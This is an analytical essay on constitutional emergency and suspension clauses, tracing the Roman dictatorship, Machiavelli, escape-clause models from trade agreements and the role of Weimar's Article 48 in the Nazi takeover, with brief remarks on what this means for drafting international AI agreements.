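# Emergency powers and suspension clauses: how they subvert constitutions, and what that means for AI agreements

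## What emergency clauses are and why constitutions have them

An emergency clause is a rule that lets named officials use extraordinary powers, or set aside ordinary limits, during a crisis. About nine in ten national constitutions contain one. A constitution is an entrenched order, meaning a set of rules deliberately made harder to change than ordinary law. This rigidity allows it to bind a government, but can be fatal in a crisis. Ministers who wait for every vote and court ruling may fail to stop an invasion, a revolt or an epidemic, but if they ignore the rules to stop it, they teach everyone that the rules give way under pressure. Constitution makers try to avoid that choice by writing the exception into the rules beforehand. The same problem arises for treaties and for the laws and agreements that governments are now drafting to limit advanced artificial intelligence.

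The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, trace the modern emergency clause to France, which adopted one in 1795. Spain's constitutions of 1808 and 1812 followed the French model, and the new states of Latin America followed Spain. (This history evidently leaves out the older American clause on habeas corpus, which deals with a single legal protection.) Absolute monarchs had no use for such provisions because no rules constrained them, so the clauses spread along with limited government. Fewer than 60 percent of sovereign states had them in 1850. Countries rarely give them up for good. Only Austria has abolished its provisions, which dated from 1934, without writing new ones. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency, the legal condition that such a clause creates, between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments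 declared one over COVID-19.

### Suspension, martial law and derogation

A suspension clause is an emergency clause that allows a government to suspend specified rights or legal protections for a time. The best-known example protects the writ of habeas corpus, which compels the government to show a judge why it is holding a person (Bomboy, 2025, *Four Cases When the Writ of Habeas Corpus Was Suspended*). The US Constitution forbids suspension of the writ "unless when in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it", but does not name who may suspend it. In *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 2*, Joseph Story concluded that Congress alone could judge whether such an emergency had arisen, and he praised the clause for restraining a power that governments are tempted to abuse in bad times. According to the annotation in Justia's *Habeas Corpus Suspension*, critical attention has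 always focused on who holds this power. The issue remains current. Bomboy reports that in May 2025 journalists asked Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, about suspending the writ.

Martial law gives soldiers authority over civilians that police, officials and courts would normally hold. In the British tradition, no statute lays down in advance how it begins or what it permits, and the ordinary courts judge the soldiers' conduct afterwards. France developed the state of siege, in which the law itself provides for the transfer of powers to the military and the legislature monitors the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that the legislature can therefore object while the emergency is still under way, whereas courts become involved only after it ends.

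In international law, derogation is a state's temporary, formally notified departure from a treaty obligation. The model is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on those rights. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out how the article works. A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must have officially proclaimed it. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other international obligations. The state must also tell the other parties at once, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why, and notify them again when it extends or ends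 the measures.

"Life of the nation" sets a high threshold. UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation* interpret a threat to it as an actual or imminent danger that affects the whole population and threatens its physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights.

Some rights stay in force whatever the danger. Article 4 allows no derogation from:

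- the right to life
- the ban on torture, on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and on medical experiments without consent
- the ban on slavery and servitude
- the ban on imprisonment for failure to fulfil a contract
- the rule that nobody may face punishment for an act that was not a crime at the time
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the article as protecting more than the rights on this list. In its view, states may never take hostages or abandon the presumption of innocence, and prisoners must always be able to ask a court to rule on whether their detention is lawful. This last protection closely resembles habeas corpus, the one thing the American clause allows a government to suspend. The Committee's practical reach is modest. In the document that sets out this interpretation, it complained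 that states had failed to give notice of emergencies and that it had sometimes learned of one only by chance, while reading a routine report.

### The six working parts

Any emergency clause has to settle six matters, even if only by not mentioning them. The table lists these matters with Bjørnskov and Voigt's figures for constitutions that have emergency provisions. Some of the figures come from an earlier dataset by Keith.

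| Part | Question | What constitutions provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What must happen, or what must someone declare to have happened? | War or aggression in 48.6 percent, internal security in 38.8, disaster in 37.6, economic emergency in 7.7 (2017) |
| Declaration | Who declares the emergency? | The head of state in 81 percent; another body must approve in 56 percent (2017) |
| Powers | What may officials then do? | Suspend rights in 69 percent (2017); often also issue decrees, censor the press or use troops at home |
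| Untouchable core | What stays beyond their reach? | Certain protected rights in almost 26 percent (2010); the legislature's existence in 15 percent (2017) |
| Duration | How long does it last? | A set period that only the legislature can extend in 35.9 percent (2017) |
| Termination | Who can end it? | No count; the two economists favour someone other than the user of the powers |

A decree (third row) is a binding rule that the executive issues without a parliamentary vote. A sunset (fifth row) is a date on which a power lapses unless someone renews it.

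Since the middle of the last century, starting an emergency has become easier in some respects. In 1950, only 6.9 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions listed disaster as a ground, and 59 percent let the head of state make the declaration. Prolonging an emergency has become harder, at least on paper, since fewer than 19 percent had the time limit with legislative consent in 1979. Approval by a second body has also become more common, up from 44 percent in 1950.

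Bjørnskov and Voigt divide the subject slightly differently, asking separately who exercises the powers and who monitors their legality. They also combine six features of the text into an index that runs from 0 (the tightest limits on the executive) to 1 (effectively no limits). Ghana's 1957 constitution scores 0.14 and its 1969 constitution scores 0.51; Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. Lacking a theory of which features matter most, Bjørnskov and Voigt simply add them up, which they acknowledge is a weakness. A clause can therefore earn a moderate score while lacking the one safeguard needed in a particular crisis. Even so, the equal averages are a reason not to judge a country's safety by the wording of its clause.

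Both texts above have large gaps. The American clause states a trigger and a power but leaves readers to infer the other four parts. Article 4 covers the trigger and the untouchable core well, but it leaves the declaration to national law, sets no maximum period and gives no outside body the power to end an emergency.

### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had a much fuller design for emergencies. Two consuls, elected for a year, shared its highest office. When a danger seemed too great for them, or when both were busy elsewhere, one consul could name a dictator, a magistrate who ranked above them both. Romans appointed dictators at least 85 times in three centuries, according to *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, the University of Michigan Press' summary of the historian Mark Wilson's book *Dictator* (2021).

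The Senate, Rome's council of leading men, usually advised the consul to name a dictator and often suggested whom. The consul then made the nomination alone, at night. He also set the dictator's task, such as fighting a war, holding elections in the consuls' absence, or driving a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off a plague. The dictator had close to absolute power within that task but little outside it, and he could not draw on the treasury without the Senate's consent. Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, whose task in 363 BC was to drive the nail, began levying troops for a war instead. He had to resign before he could go to war, and he faced prosecution the following year.

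The traditional account adds a limit of six months. The ancient historians Livy and Dionysius report it for the first dictators, but Wilson doubts that it was ever a standing rule. Some dictators served longer, as the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* notes in its review of *Dictator* (2022), and Wilson thinks that a custom of resigning as soon as the task was done replaced the early limit. In 66 cases, only one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate. Díaz Fernández (2023), in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, stresses the implication that custom and mutual trust, probably without any statute, restrained dictators. If Wilson is right, Rome is a weaker precedent for written time limits than its later admirers supposed.

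After the war with Hannibal the office fell out of use for 120 years. Commanders with extended terms fought the long foreign wars, and a consul could more often stay in Rome to hold the elections. Then Sulla, a general who had marched on the city with his army, revived the title in 82 BC and dropped most of the limits:

- No consul named him. The consuls were absent, and a popular assembly passed a law making him dictator.
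- His task was to write laws and reconstitute the state, which had no natural boundary and put the Republic's institutions themselves within his reach.
- He had no fixed term.
- He received immunity for everything he had done and would do.

Sulla did keep one custom of the old dictatorship by resigning once he considered the work finished. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later distinguished commissarial dictatorship, which restores the existing constitution, from sovereign dictatorship, which creates a new one. The old office roughly fits the first type, and Sulla's the second.

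Caesar abandoned what remained of the custom in stages. He first became dictator in 49 BC, for eleven days, to hold elections, much as earlier dictators had. He held the office again in 48 and 47, was appointed for ten years in 46, and early in 44 became *dictator perpetuo*, dictator without a term. According to the review of *Dictator*, Wilson takes *perpetuo* to mean "uninterrupted", so Caesar might still have stepped down one day. But he no longer had a task that obliged him to resign once it was done. Within weeks a group of senators killed him, and Mark Antony had the office abolished.

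### Machiavelli's defence of the office

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, chapter I.34 of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), Machiavelli argues that Rome's tyranny came from the power certain citizens had gained through long commands, rather than from the office of dictator. He was answering an earlier writer who blamed the dictatorship because Caesar could not have given his rule an honest public title without it. Machiavelli replies that these citizens would have found another title, for it is "forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". The example of Augustus supports him, since Augustus refused the dictatorship when it was offered in 22 BC and ruled anyway.

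Machiavelli then explains why the office had been safe. The dictator served briefly, and although he could decide on remedies without consultation and punish without appeal, he could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's old institutions with new ones. The Romans were also not yet corrupt. Machiavelli argues that a would-be tyrant needs great wealth and many partisans, which nobody can gather where people observe the laws. He also thought it shrewd to have the consuls name the dictator, because the appointment humbled them and they would resent it less if they had made it themselves.

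He warns that republics without a dictator or some similar authority will always come to ruin in grave emergencies. Ordinary institutions move slowly because each council or magistrate needs the agreement of others, and some dangers require a faster response. A republic without a lawful emergency procedure must therefore either keep its rules and perish or break them to survive. He thinks breaking them is harmful even when it works, because once people are used to seeing the rules broken for good ends, someone will break them for bad ends under the same pretext. He commends Venice for letting a few citizens decide urgent matters together.

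The argument for having some emergency procedure is strong, but the argument that the procedure is safe is much weaker. Machiavelli claims that dictators did only good as long as Rome appointed them by public order, which excludes Sulla and Caesar almost by definition. Yet an assembly did vote to make Sulla dictator, with his army behind him, so a legal form can outlast the freedom that gave it value. Machiavelli's two main points are also in tension. If titles add nothing to force, a lawful pretext should not matter either, but his warning about precedent depends on it mattering a great deal. Finally, his case for safety depends on incorruptible citizens, and no drafter can write that condition into a clause.

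Rome's example leaves open the practical question of when a device for protecting a political order becomes a way to overturn it. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists' note to the *Siracusa Principles* counts unwarranted declarations of emergency or martial law among the main instruments that governments have used to repress rights. Checking whether a declaration was lawful catches only part of the danger. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, but a ruler who can achieve his aim through a lawful declaration doesn't need an unlawful one, as Germany found with Article 48 of the Weimar constitution.

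## Why an emergency clause can become the cheapest way to break the rules

A ruler who wants to escape a constitution's limits can try to amend it, which is lawful but slow and requires the consent of people who may refuse. He can also declare an emergency and use the extraordinary powers to do what an amendment would have allowed. This is a form of defection, which means breaking or escaping rules one had agreed to keep, whether openly or under legal cover. He is tempted to defect this way whenever it is easier than passing an amendment.

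### The cost of the cheapest exit

Let A be the cost to the ruler of a formal amendment, including the votes he must win, the concessions he must make and the delay. Let E be the cost of invoking the emergency clause, such as persuading a cabinet or parliament to go along. Someone may also check the declaration and punish an abuse. If this happens with probability p, and the penalty costs him P, he should expect to lose pP on average. The order is then only as entrenched as its cheapest exit:

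exit cost = the lower of A and (E + pP)

Suppose that A = 100, E = 20, p = 0.25 and P = 160. The expected penalty is 40, so the emergency route costs 60, compared with 100 for an amendment. If the ruler then fills the courts with loyalists and p falls to 0.05, the expected penalty falls to 8 and the cost of the emergency route falls to 28, although the text of the constitution has not changed.

Making amendment harder would not help, because the exit cost would still be 60 even if drafters doubled A to 200. To raise the exit cost to the original A of 100, they would have to double the expected penalty, for instance by raising p to 0.5. With captured courts, they would need a penalty of 1,600, which probably nobody could impose.

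When formal amendment is difficult, people may even turn to other routes. In *The Function of Article V*, the legal scholar Huq reports a common view that Americans have changed their constitution informally, through the courts and exceptionally important statutes, because the amendment rule is so demanding. Huq himself thinks the rule has been more useful than its critics allow. Such informal change is usually not usurpation, but it also involves taking the easier route.

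The formula treats p as fixed, but emergency powers often include ways to lower it, such as censorship and detention. So a ruler might face a penalty of 60 for his first declaration and much less for every step after it.

### Putting a price on exceptions

If E is too low, one remedy is to raise it. Political scientists have worked out how far to raise it in trade agreements, most of which contain an escape clause, a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating or leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. In every period an unforeseen shock, such as a surge of imports, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. That pressure determines B, the government's gain from raising its barriers. Each government knows the pressure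 it faces now, but not the pressure either will face later.

Suppose first that the agreement has no escape clause. Each government does best by protecting its own firms while the other keeps its market open, but both lose if both do it. They can keep the peace by threatening to end cooperation forever after a single violation. The threat works only if the largest gain that any shock could produce is smaller than the value of all the future cooperation it would destroy. With V for the value of cooperation in each period and δ for the weight (between 0 and 1) that a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, the condition is:

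largest B < δV / (1 − δ)

One sufficiently bad shock can therefore finish the agreement.

With an escape clause that costs k to use, a government keeps its promise as long as B is below k. When B is higher, it raises its barriers, pays k in public, and returns to the agreement in the next period. Its partner tolerates this because it may one day need the same relief. The cost must exceed the gain in quiet times, or governments will use the clause constantly and the agreement will achieve little. But it must be less than the gain in real hardship, or the clause will offer no relief. The cost also has a ceiling, K, at which a government would do equally well by paying and returning or by leaving for good. If k is above K, a government under severe pressure leaves, and in the model the agreement sooner or later collapses.

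A government pays without being forced because it wants to keep its reputation. The international institution only verifies the payment and tells the other members.

Rosendorff and Milner find support in the history of GATT, the postwar trade agreement. Its formal escape clause, Article XIX, set a high standard of proof and entitled the injured exporters to compensation or retaliation. Governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the antidumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Those rules let them tax imports sold at unfairly low prices and required no compensation. The two procedures cover different complaints, so the easier requirements may not explain the whole gap. Still, a carefully designed escape clause is of little use when governments have an easier substitute. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments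 responded by banning one popular substitute, under which exporters "voluntarily" limited their sales. They also made Article XIX easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years.

Currency agreements illustrate both errors. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates let a country devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium". Economists could not agree on what the term meant, and governments appealed to it often. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about realignments, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

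Susanne Lohmann had proposed a similar design for central banks in 1992. A government can lower inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does, but such a banker will do too little to stabilize output after a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to override the banker, but incurs a loss if it does. After a small shock, an override isn't worth that loss, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock, the threat of an override becomes credible, and the banker gives way. This arrangement does better than full independence if the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the size of the loss.

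### Where pricing fails

A penalty for using emergency powers works when a government gains more from those powers in a crisis than in quiet times. Suppose an honest government gains 30 from them in quiet times and 70 in a crisis. With a penalty of 50, it would use them only in a crisis. Outsiders wouldn't have to know how bad things are, because they could infer a crisis from the government's willingness to accept the penalty. This is valuable in trade, where *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) assumes that governments have private information about the political pressure on them.

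A usurper gains 200 from emergency powers whether or not there is a crisis, because he wants to stay in power. He will readily accept a loss of 50 to use them. A loss above 200 would stop him, but it would also stop the honest government in a crisis, when the powers are worth only 70 to it. The usurper will accept any loss that an honest government would accept, so no single loss can stop him without also stopping the honest government.

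The trade model also assumes that a government accepts k because it wants to return to the agreement afterwards. A ruler who places no value on returning has a K of about zero and would give up nothing to preserve the order. If he still invokes the clause, he does so because legal cover makes resistance less likely.

Someone other than the ruler therefore has to check the facts, so that the ruler loses more by declaring a false emergency than a real one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a ruler loses 20 by declaring any emergency, and that an independent court imposes a further penalty of 300 whenever it finds no crisis. If the court is right nine times in ten, a ruler who makes a false declaration loses 20 + 0.9 × 300 = 290 on average, which deters the usurper. A ruler who declares an emergency in a real crisis loses 20 + 0.1 × 300 = 50 on average, which the honest government will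 accept. The court's task is much harder than that of a trade institution, which only has to verify a payment. The court must also stay out of the ruler's control long enough to impose the penalty.

Even a court that always judges correctly whether an emergency is real can't stop a usurper from waiting for a real flood or revolt, declaring a justified emergency at a cost of 50 or less, and abusing the powers afterwards. Drafters therefore also need to limit the powers and how long they last, using tools such as supermajority escalators (each extension needs a larger majority than the last), sunset clauses, or a division of authority between those who declare an emergency and those who use or end it.

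The available data partly fit this account. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters where declaring one is easier, but found no such effect for emergencies over political turmoil. Perhaps a government whose survival is at stake hardly cares how difficult the declaration is. But an honest government facing a violent revolt might not care either, so the result doesn't show which governments are usurping power. The same study suggests that even governments installed by military coups respond to constitutional constraints, so a ruler indifferent to every rule looks like an extreme case. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that basic human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to call, and considers it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to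 gain power.

### Why opponents must agree that a line was crossed

Somebody has to impose the penalty P on a ruler who commands the police and the army. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens can deter a ruler from violating their rights if they act together, but acting alone is dangerous, so each will act only if he expects others to do so. Constitutional limits hold when officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

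Suppose a ruler stays in office unless two groups both resist him. Each group loses 3 if his abuse succeeds, and loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance works. A group therefore loses 3 if it stays at home, 4 if it resists alone, and only 1 if both resist. Each group should resist only if it believes the chance that the other will join is more than one in three, so both may stay at home even though they would be better off resisting together. The ruler can also harm one group and reward the other, which is one reason citizens find it hard to coordinate without help.

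Clear constitutional rules can help people resist abuses together. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, point out that citizens disagree about rights and procedures, which makes spontaneous joint resistance nearly impossible. A well-known limit gives them a focal point, a signal each can expect the others to act on. The same reasoning applies inside the state. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that when everyone knows the legal limits, and knows that everyone else knows them, administrators can better predict whether their colleagues will carry out an order that violates rights.

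A vague trigger removes the focal point. If a constitution allows an emergency whenever "public order" is in danger, the ruler's supporters will judge that the condition is met, and some of his opponents may be frightened enough to agree. Others may be sure the danger is invented but doubt that their neighbours think so too. In the example above, their estimate of the chance of joint resistance then drops below one in three, and nobody resists. In the cheapest-exit formula, p has fallen even though the courts and the penalty are unchanged. This also counters Machiavelli's claim that names add nothing to force, because a lawful name can stop opponents from acting together, so that the ruler needs less force.

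Precision alone is not enough, because the public has to be able to apply the rule. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) asks how an institution can be flexible without "opening the back door to defections". She argues that a commitment binds policymakers only when an audience can notice and punish a breach. Voters can impose the heaviest political penalty by removing a government, but millions of people can coordinate only on a simple rule with few exceptions. Specialists can follow a complicated rule, but they are few and have other means of punishment. A long technical definition of an emergency may therefore protect a constitution no better than a vague one. A deadline for a vote is easier for the public to enforce than a test of whether a rebellion truly threatens the state, because everyone can see when the deadline has passed without a vote.

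Mittal and Weingast concede that scholars know too little about how focal points arise. Rival elites often create them through pacts during crises, which is of limited help to a drafter trying to create one through better wording.

### The case against having no exit

Machiavelli argued that a republic with no emergency clause must break its rules or perish in an emergency. The trade model supports him, because an agreement with no escape clause behaves exactly like one whose clause is too burdensome to use. Mittal and Weingast likewise argue that a constitution lasts only if people can adapt it from within when shocks occur.

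The two views lead to different predictions. If the main danger is that emergency clauses give rulers an easy way around the rules, we should expect abuse to be concentrated where declaring an emergency is easy and checks are weak. We should also expect rulers to follow legal procedures while they change the constitutional order, and tighter clauses to reduce the damage. If the main danger is rigidity, we should expect governments without a usable clause to act outside the law in a severe crisis, and open violations to become more common once clauses are tightened beyond some point.

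There is evidence for both views. For the first, Bjørnskov and colleagues found that among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) also associates more permissive provisions with more unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. However, it associates better rule of law with more unlawful behaviour too, which would be unexpected on either view.

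The 2018 study supports the second view. It found that countries without emergency provisions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, so omitting the clause evidently does not prevent such declarations. This simple comparison cannot show that the missing clause was the cause. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that emergencies were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Governments may be skipping a step they find too burdensome, although every additional requirement also creates another way to act unlawfully.

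Rosendorff and Milner note that the main Cold War arms control agreements had no clause for temporary suspension, though some allowed a party to withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that governments had less reason to fear sudden domestic pressure over missiles than over imports. Without a suspension clause, a government in a brief emergency must either comply in full or leave the agreement. The drafters of triggers for an international AI agreement will also have to decide whether to limit governments to those two options.

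## How Article 48 helped to end the Weimar Republic

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first parliamentary democracy, lasted from 1919 to 1933, and the wording of Article 48 of its constitution stayed the same throughout. The article let the president take emergency measures with the signature of a single minister, and a simple majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament, could revoke them. Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until 1925, used the article heavily and then gave the powers back. Under his successor, the former general Paul von Hindenburg, decrees largely replaced ordinary laws. In 1933 Adolf Hitler used the article to arrest his opponents shortly before the Reichstag voted him the power to legislate.

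### What the constitution allowed

Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public security and order if they were "seriously disturbed or endangered", with the help of the army if need be. He could also temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property. A separate paragraph let him use troops against a state, such as Bavaria or Prussia, that failed in its duties to the national government (the Reich).

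The drafters made Article 48 broad deliberately. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) explains that they disliked the rigid state of siege of the First World War and wanted something more flexible. In an earlier version, the president would intervene "with the help of the armed forces". Four parties added the equivalent of "if need be", which opened the article to civilian emergencies and even to lawmaking by decree. The president also did not have to proclaim an emergency formally, so no single public act marked its beginning.

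The constitution provided several checks. The president had to inform the Reichstag of his measures at once and withdraw them if it demanded. Article 50 required the chancellor or the responsible minister to countersign his orders. But because the president could also appoint and dismiss chancellors, the countersignature restrained him only while the chancellor depended more on parliament than on the president.

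Article 48 also called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. The cabinet had asked for a draft in June 1919. In 1924 a senior Berlin judge, A. Freymuth, was writing about "the missing law" in an article the government kept on file (Archivportal-D, *Artikel 48 der Reichsverfassung*). Later attempts failed partly because Hindenburg refused to have his powers limited, according to Raithel and Strenge. Governments instead used a model decree that the justice ministry had written in 1919. It contained paragraphs for suspending rights, transferring executive power and increasing penalties, which ministers could combine as needed.

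Article 48's worst weakness was that the president could use Article 25 to punish deputies who revoked a decree. Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, with a new election to follow within sixty days. If deputies revoked a decree, he could dissolve the Reichstag and issue the decree again while no parliament was sitting to object. The new Reichstag could revoke it once more, but would risk another dissolution. Article 25 did forbid dissolving the Reichstag twice for the same reason, but this gave little protection because the government could give a different reason the second time.

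### Ebert's decrees and the enabling acts of 1923

Counts of Ebert's decrees differ because they cover different years and different kinds of decree. Stibbe's *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* (2024) gives 50 extraordinary decrees for 1919, including some under a provisional law that preceded the constitution, and another 70 for 1920 to 1923. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* gives 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone, all against economic dangers. Raithel and Strenge find only a little over a dozen decrees up to 1921 that both suspended rights and transferred executive power. A total of 136 for Ebert's whole presidency also circulates. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together.

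Most of the early decrees dealt with left-wing unrest in a particular town or region. Some lasted a long time. Leipzig, for example, spent most of a year under successive states of siege. But Ebert's governments learned from experience. In the spring of 1920 army commanders used special tribunals to condemn insurgents in the Ruhr to death, and in April ministers agreed that civilian authorities should keep executive power in future emergencies. When right-wing extremists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, Ebert issued decrees to protect the republic, and within weeks the Reichstag replaced them with a law.

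He also stretched the article. In October 1922 he used it to ban speculation in foreign currency, although a falling currency is not obviously a threat to "public security and order". A year later, during hyperinflation and with Bavaria's right-wing government defying Berlin, he placed the whole country under a military state of emergency. The army then deposed the left-wing governments of Saxony and Thuringia, which included Communists, but took no comparable action against Bavaria. The Social Democrats left the cabinet in protest.

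For the economic crisis itself, the government went to the Reichstag. An enabling act is a law by which parliament lends the executive some of its power to legislate. The Reichstag passed two in late 1923, each by a two-thirds majority because they touched on the constitution. Stibbe describes the limits:

- The act of 13 October was to lapse if the government or its party composition changed, and by 31 March 1924 at the latest. It ended after three weeks, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet. Ministers had issued 45 decrees.
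- The act of 8 December expired on 15 February 1924 and did not allow departures from the constitution. Ministers had to consult a committee of fifteen deputies before issuing a decree. They issued 68.
- The Reichstag could repeal either act at any time.

The decrees helped to create a new currency, cut thousands of public jobs and overrode the eight-hour working day, one of the main achievements of the 1918 revolution. The Social Democrats supported the December act even though they were in opposition and could have blocked it. One of them, Eduard Bernstein, defended the vote by arguing that the president would otherwise dissolve the Reichstag and rule under Article 48 until the election. So politicians understood this loophole seven years before Brüning used it.

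Ebert ended the military emergency on 28 February 1924, at the request of the army chief, Hans von Seeckt. The interior minister kept some special powers, including some over basic rights, for another eight months. After that, no president declared an emergency for the rest of the decade, and Article 48 served only to cancel old decrees.

### July 1930 and government by decree

In March 1930 the governing coalition broke up over how to pay for unemployment benefits. Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Centre Party, the main Catholic party, to lead a cabinet without a majority. In July the Reichstag rejected a central part of Brüning's finance bill by 256 votes to 204, and on 16 July Hindenburg put the measures into force by decree. No president had previously decreed something the Reichstag had just voted down.

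Two days later the Reichstag revoked the decree by 236 votes to 221. Brüning immediately read out Hindenburg's order dissolving parliament. Hindenburg formally withdrew the decree, as the constitution required, but on 26 July he issued another that contained largely the same measures and also enacted the budget itself. In the September election the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107.

The new Reichstag could also have revoked the decrees, but deputies rejected motions to do so by 292 votes to 254, according to the index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the published record of Reichstag debates. The Social Democrats had voted against Brüning in July but now tolerated him, because they feared that his fall would bring the Nazis closer to power. The threat of dissolution could now protect a decree without being carried out, because deputies who opposed the decree also had to consider who would gain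 from another election.

Decrees soon outnumbered laws:

| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Presidential emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 42 | 41 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60 | 13 |

The numbers of laws, and of decrees for 1931 and 1932, come from Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953). Other counts give 44 decrees for 1931 and as many as 66 for 1932. These differences matter little, because one decree could cover a whole programme of taxes, wages and policing. Schneider adds that many decrees let ministers issue further rules or change existing ones, so power passed from the Reichstag to the president and then to the cabinet.

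Most of Ebert's decrees responded to a particular disturbance, whereas Hindenburg's became the normal way of governing. The number of decrees does not distinguish the two presidents, because Ebert also issued many.

### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia was by far the largest state, and its police answered to a coalition led by the Social Democrats. On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg signed a decree making the new chancellor, Franz von Papen, commissioner for Prussia. Papen dismissed the Prussian ministers, claiming that they could not or would not control political violence. The legal magazine Justice rightly calls this an unprecedented attack on Prussia's elected government, but Ebert's government had already used the army to remove ministers in two other states, Saxony and Thuringia.

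The dismissed ministers sued rather than resist by force. Their case went to the State Court in Leipzig, which settled disputes between the Reich and the states. On 25 October the court ruled that Papen's commissioners could go on running the administration, but that the old ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the state governments voted on national laws.

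The court's ruling left the old ministers with very little power, but that power was still an obstacle. When Hitler first visited the Reichsrat as chancellor, on 2 February 1933, the delegates of the government Papen had dismissed were sitting there. Four days later Hindenburg signed another emergency decree, which transferred Prussia's votes to Papen. The old ministers sued again the next day. Schneider reports that only Bavaria and Baden protested when the Reichsrat excluded the old ministers' delegates, and the case lapsed when the ministers resigned in March. The court had taken three months to decide the first case, and the government used the same emergency power to undo the ruling.

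### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg had appointed Hitler on 30 January to lead a coalition with conservatives, and an election was due on 5 March. On the night of 27 February a fire damaged the Reichstag building. The government blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 for the "protection of people and state".

It suspended all seven rights "until further notice". It also let the Reich government take over a state's powers if the government itself judged that the state had failed to take the measures needed to restore order. Other paragraphs imposed the death penalty for several crimes.

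Raithel and Strenge show that the paragraph suspending rights in Hitler's decree repeated, almost word for word, the model decree of 1919 and the decrees that Ebert had based on it. Even "until further notice" was a stock phrase. Ebert's decrees had no end date either, and he ended his emergencies when he judged that they were over. Raithel and Strenge argue that the Nazis broke completely with earlier practice in their aims and methods, but that the familiar form made the decree look legal and so made the seizure of power easier. This fits the account of resistance as a coordination problem, because officials and voters who had lived with such decrees for fourteen years had no obvious signal that this one was different.

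The police, now reinforced by Nazi stormtroopers, used the decree to arrest Communists and Social Democrats and to close newspapers. The government used it to install commissioners in the states the Nazis did not yet control. Although Communist violence was the only justification given in the decree's preamble, officials later used it against church groups and opponents of vaccination. The seven rights remained suspended until the regime fell in 1945.

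### The Enabling Act

The Enabling Act of 24 March 1933 gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without the Reichstag. The Reichstag passed it under Article 76, the rule for constitutional amendments, which was legally separate from Article 48. Accounts often conflate the two. The Holocaust Memorial Museum, for example, writes that Hitler relied on "the precedent of Article 48" to pass the act. Its models were the enabling acts of 1923. Schneider found that the interior ministry's first proposal copied the wording of the December 1923 act almost exactly.

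President Hindenburg was willing to sign decrees for Hitler, but Hitler wanted more power than Article 48 could give him. Each decree needed Hindenburg's signature, and the Reichstag could in theory revoke it. The Enabling Act let the cabinet pass laws on its own authority, including laws that departed from the constitution. The cabinet could also adopt the budget, borrow money and approve treaties without parliament.

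An amendment required two-thirds of the Reichstag's members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The newly elected Reichstag had 647 deputies, so at least 432 had to attend. The 81 Communists could not, because the government had excluded them and arrested many. If the Social Democrats and even one of the smaller Catholic parties had also stayed away, the Reichstag could not have voted. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, therefore proposed a rule of procedure that counted deputies as present if they were absent without an excuse. Only the Social Democrats objected. In Schneider's view, the Reichstag abandoned the constitution by accepting this rule, before it voted on the act itself.

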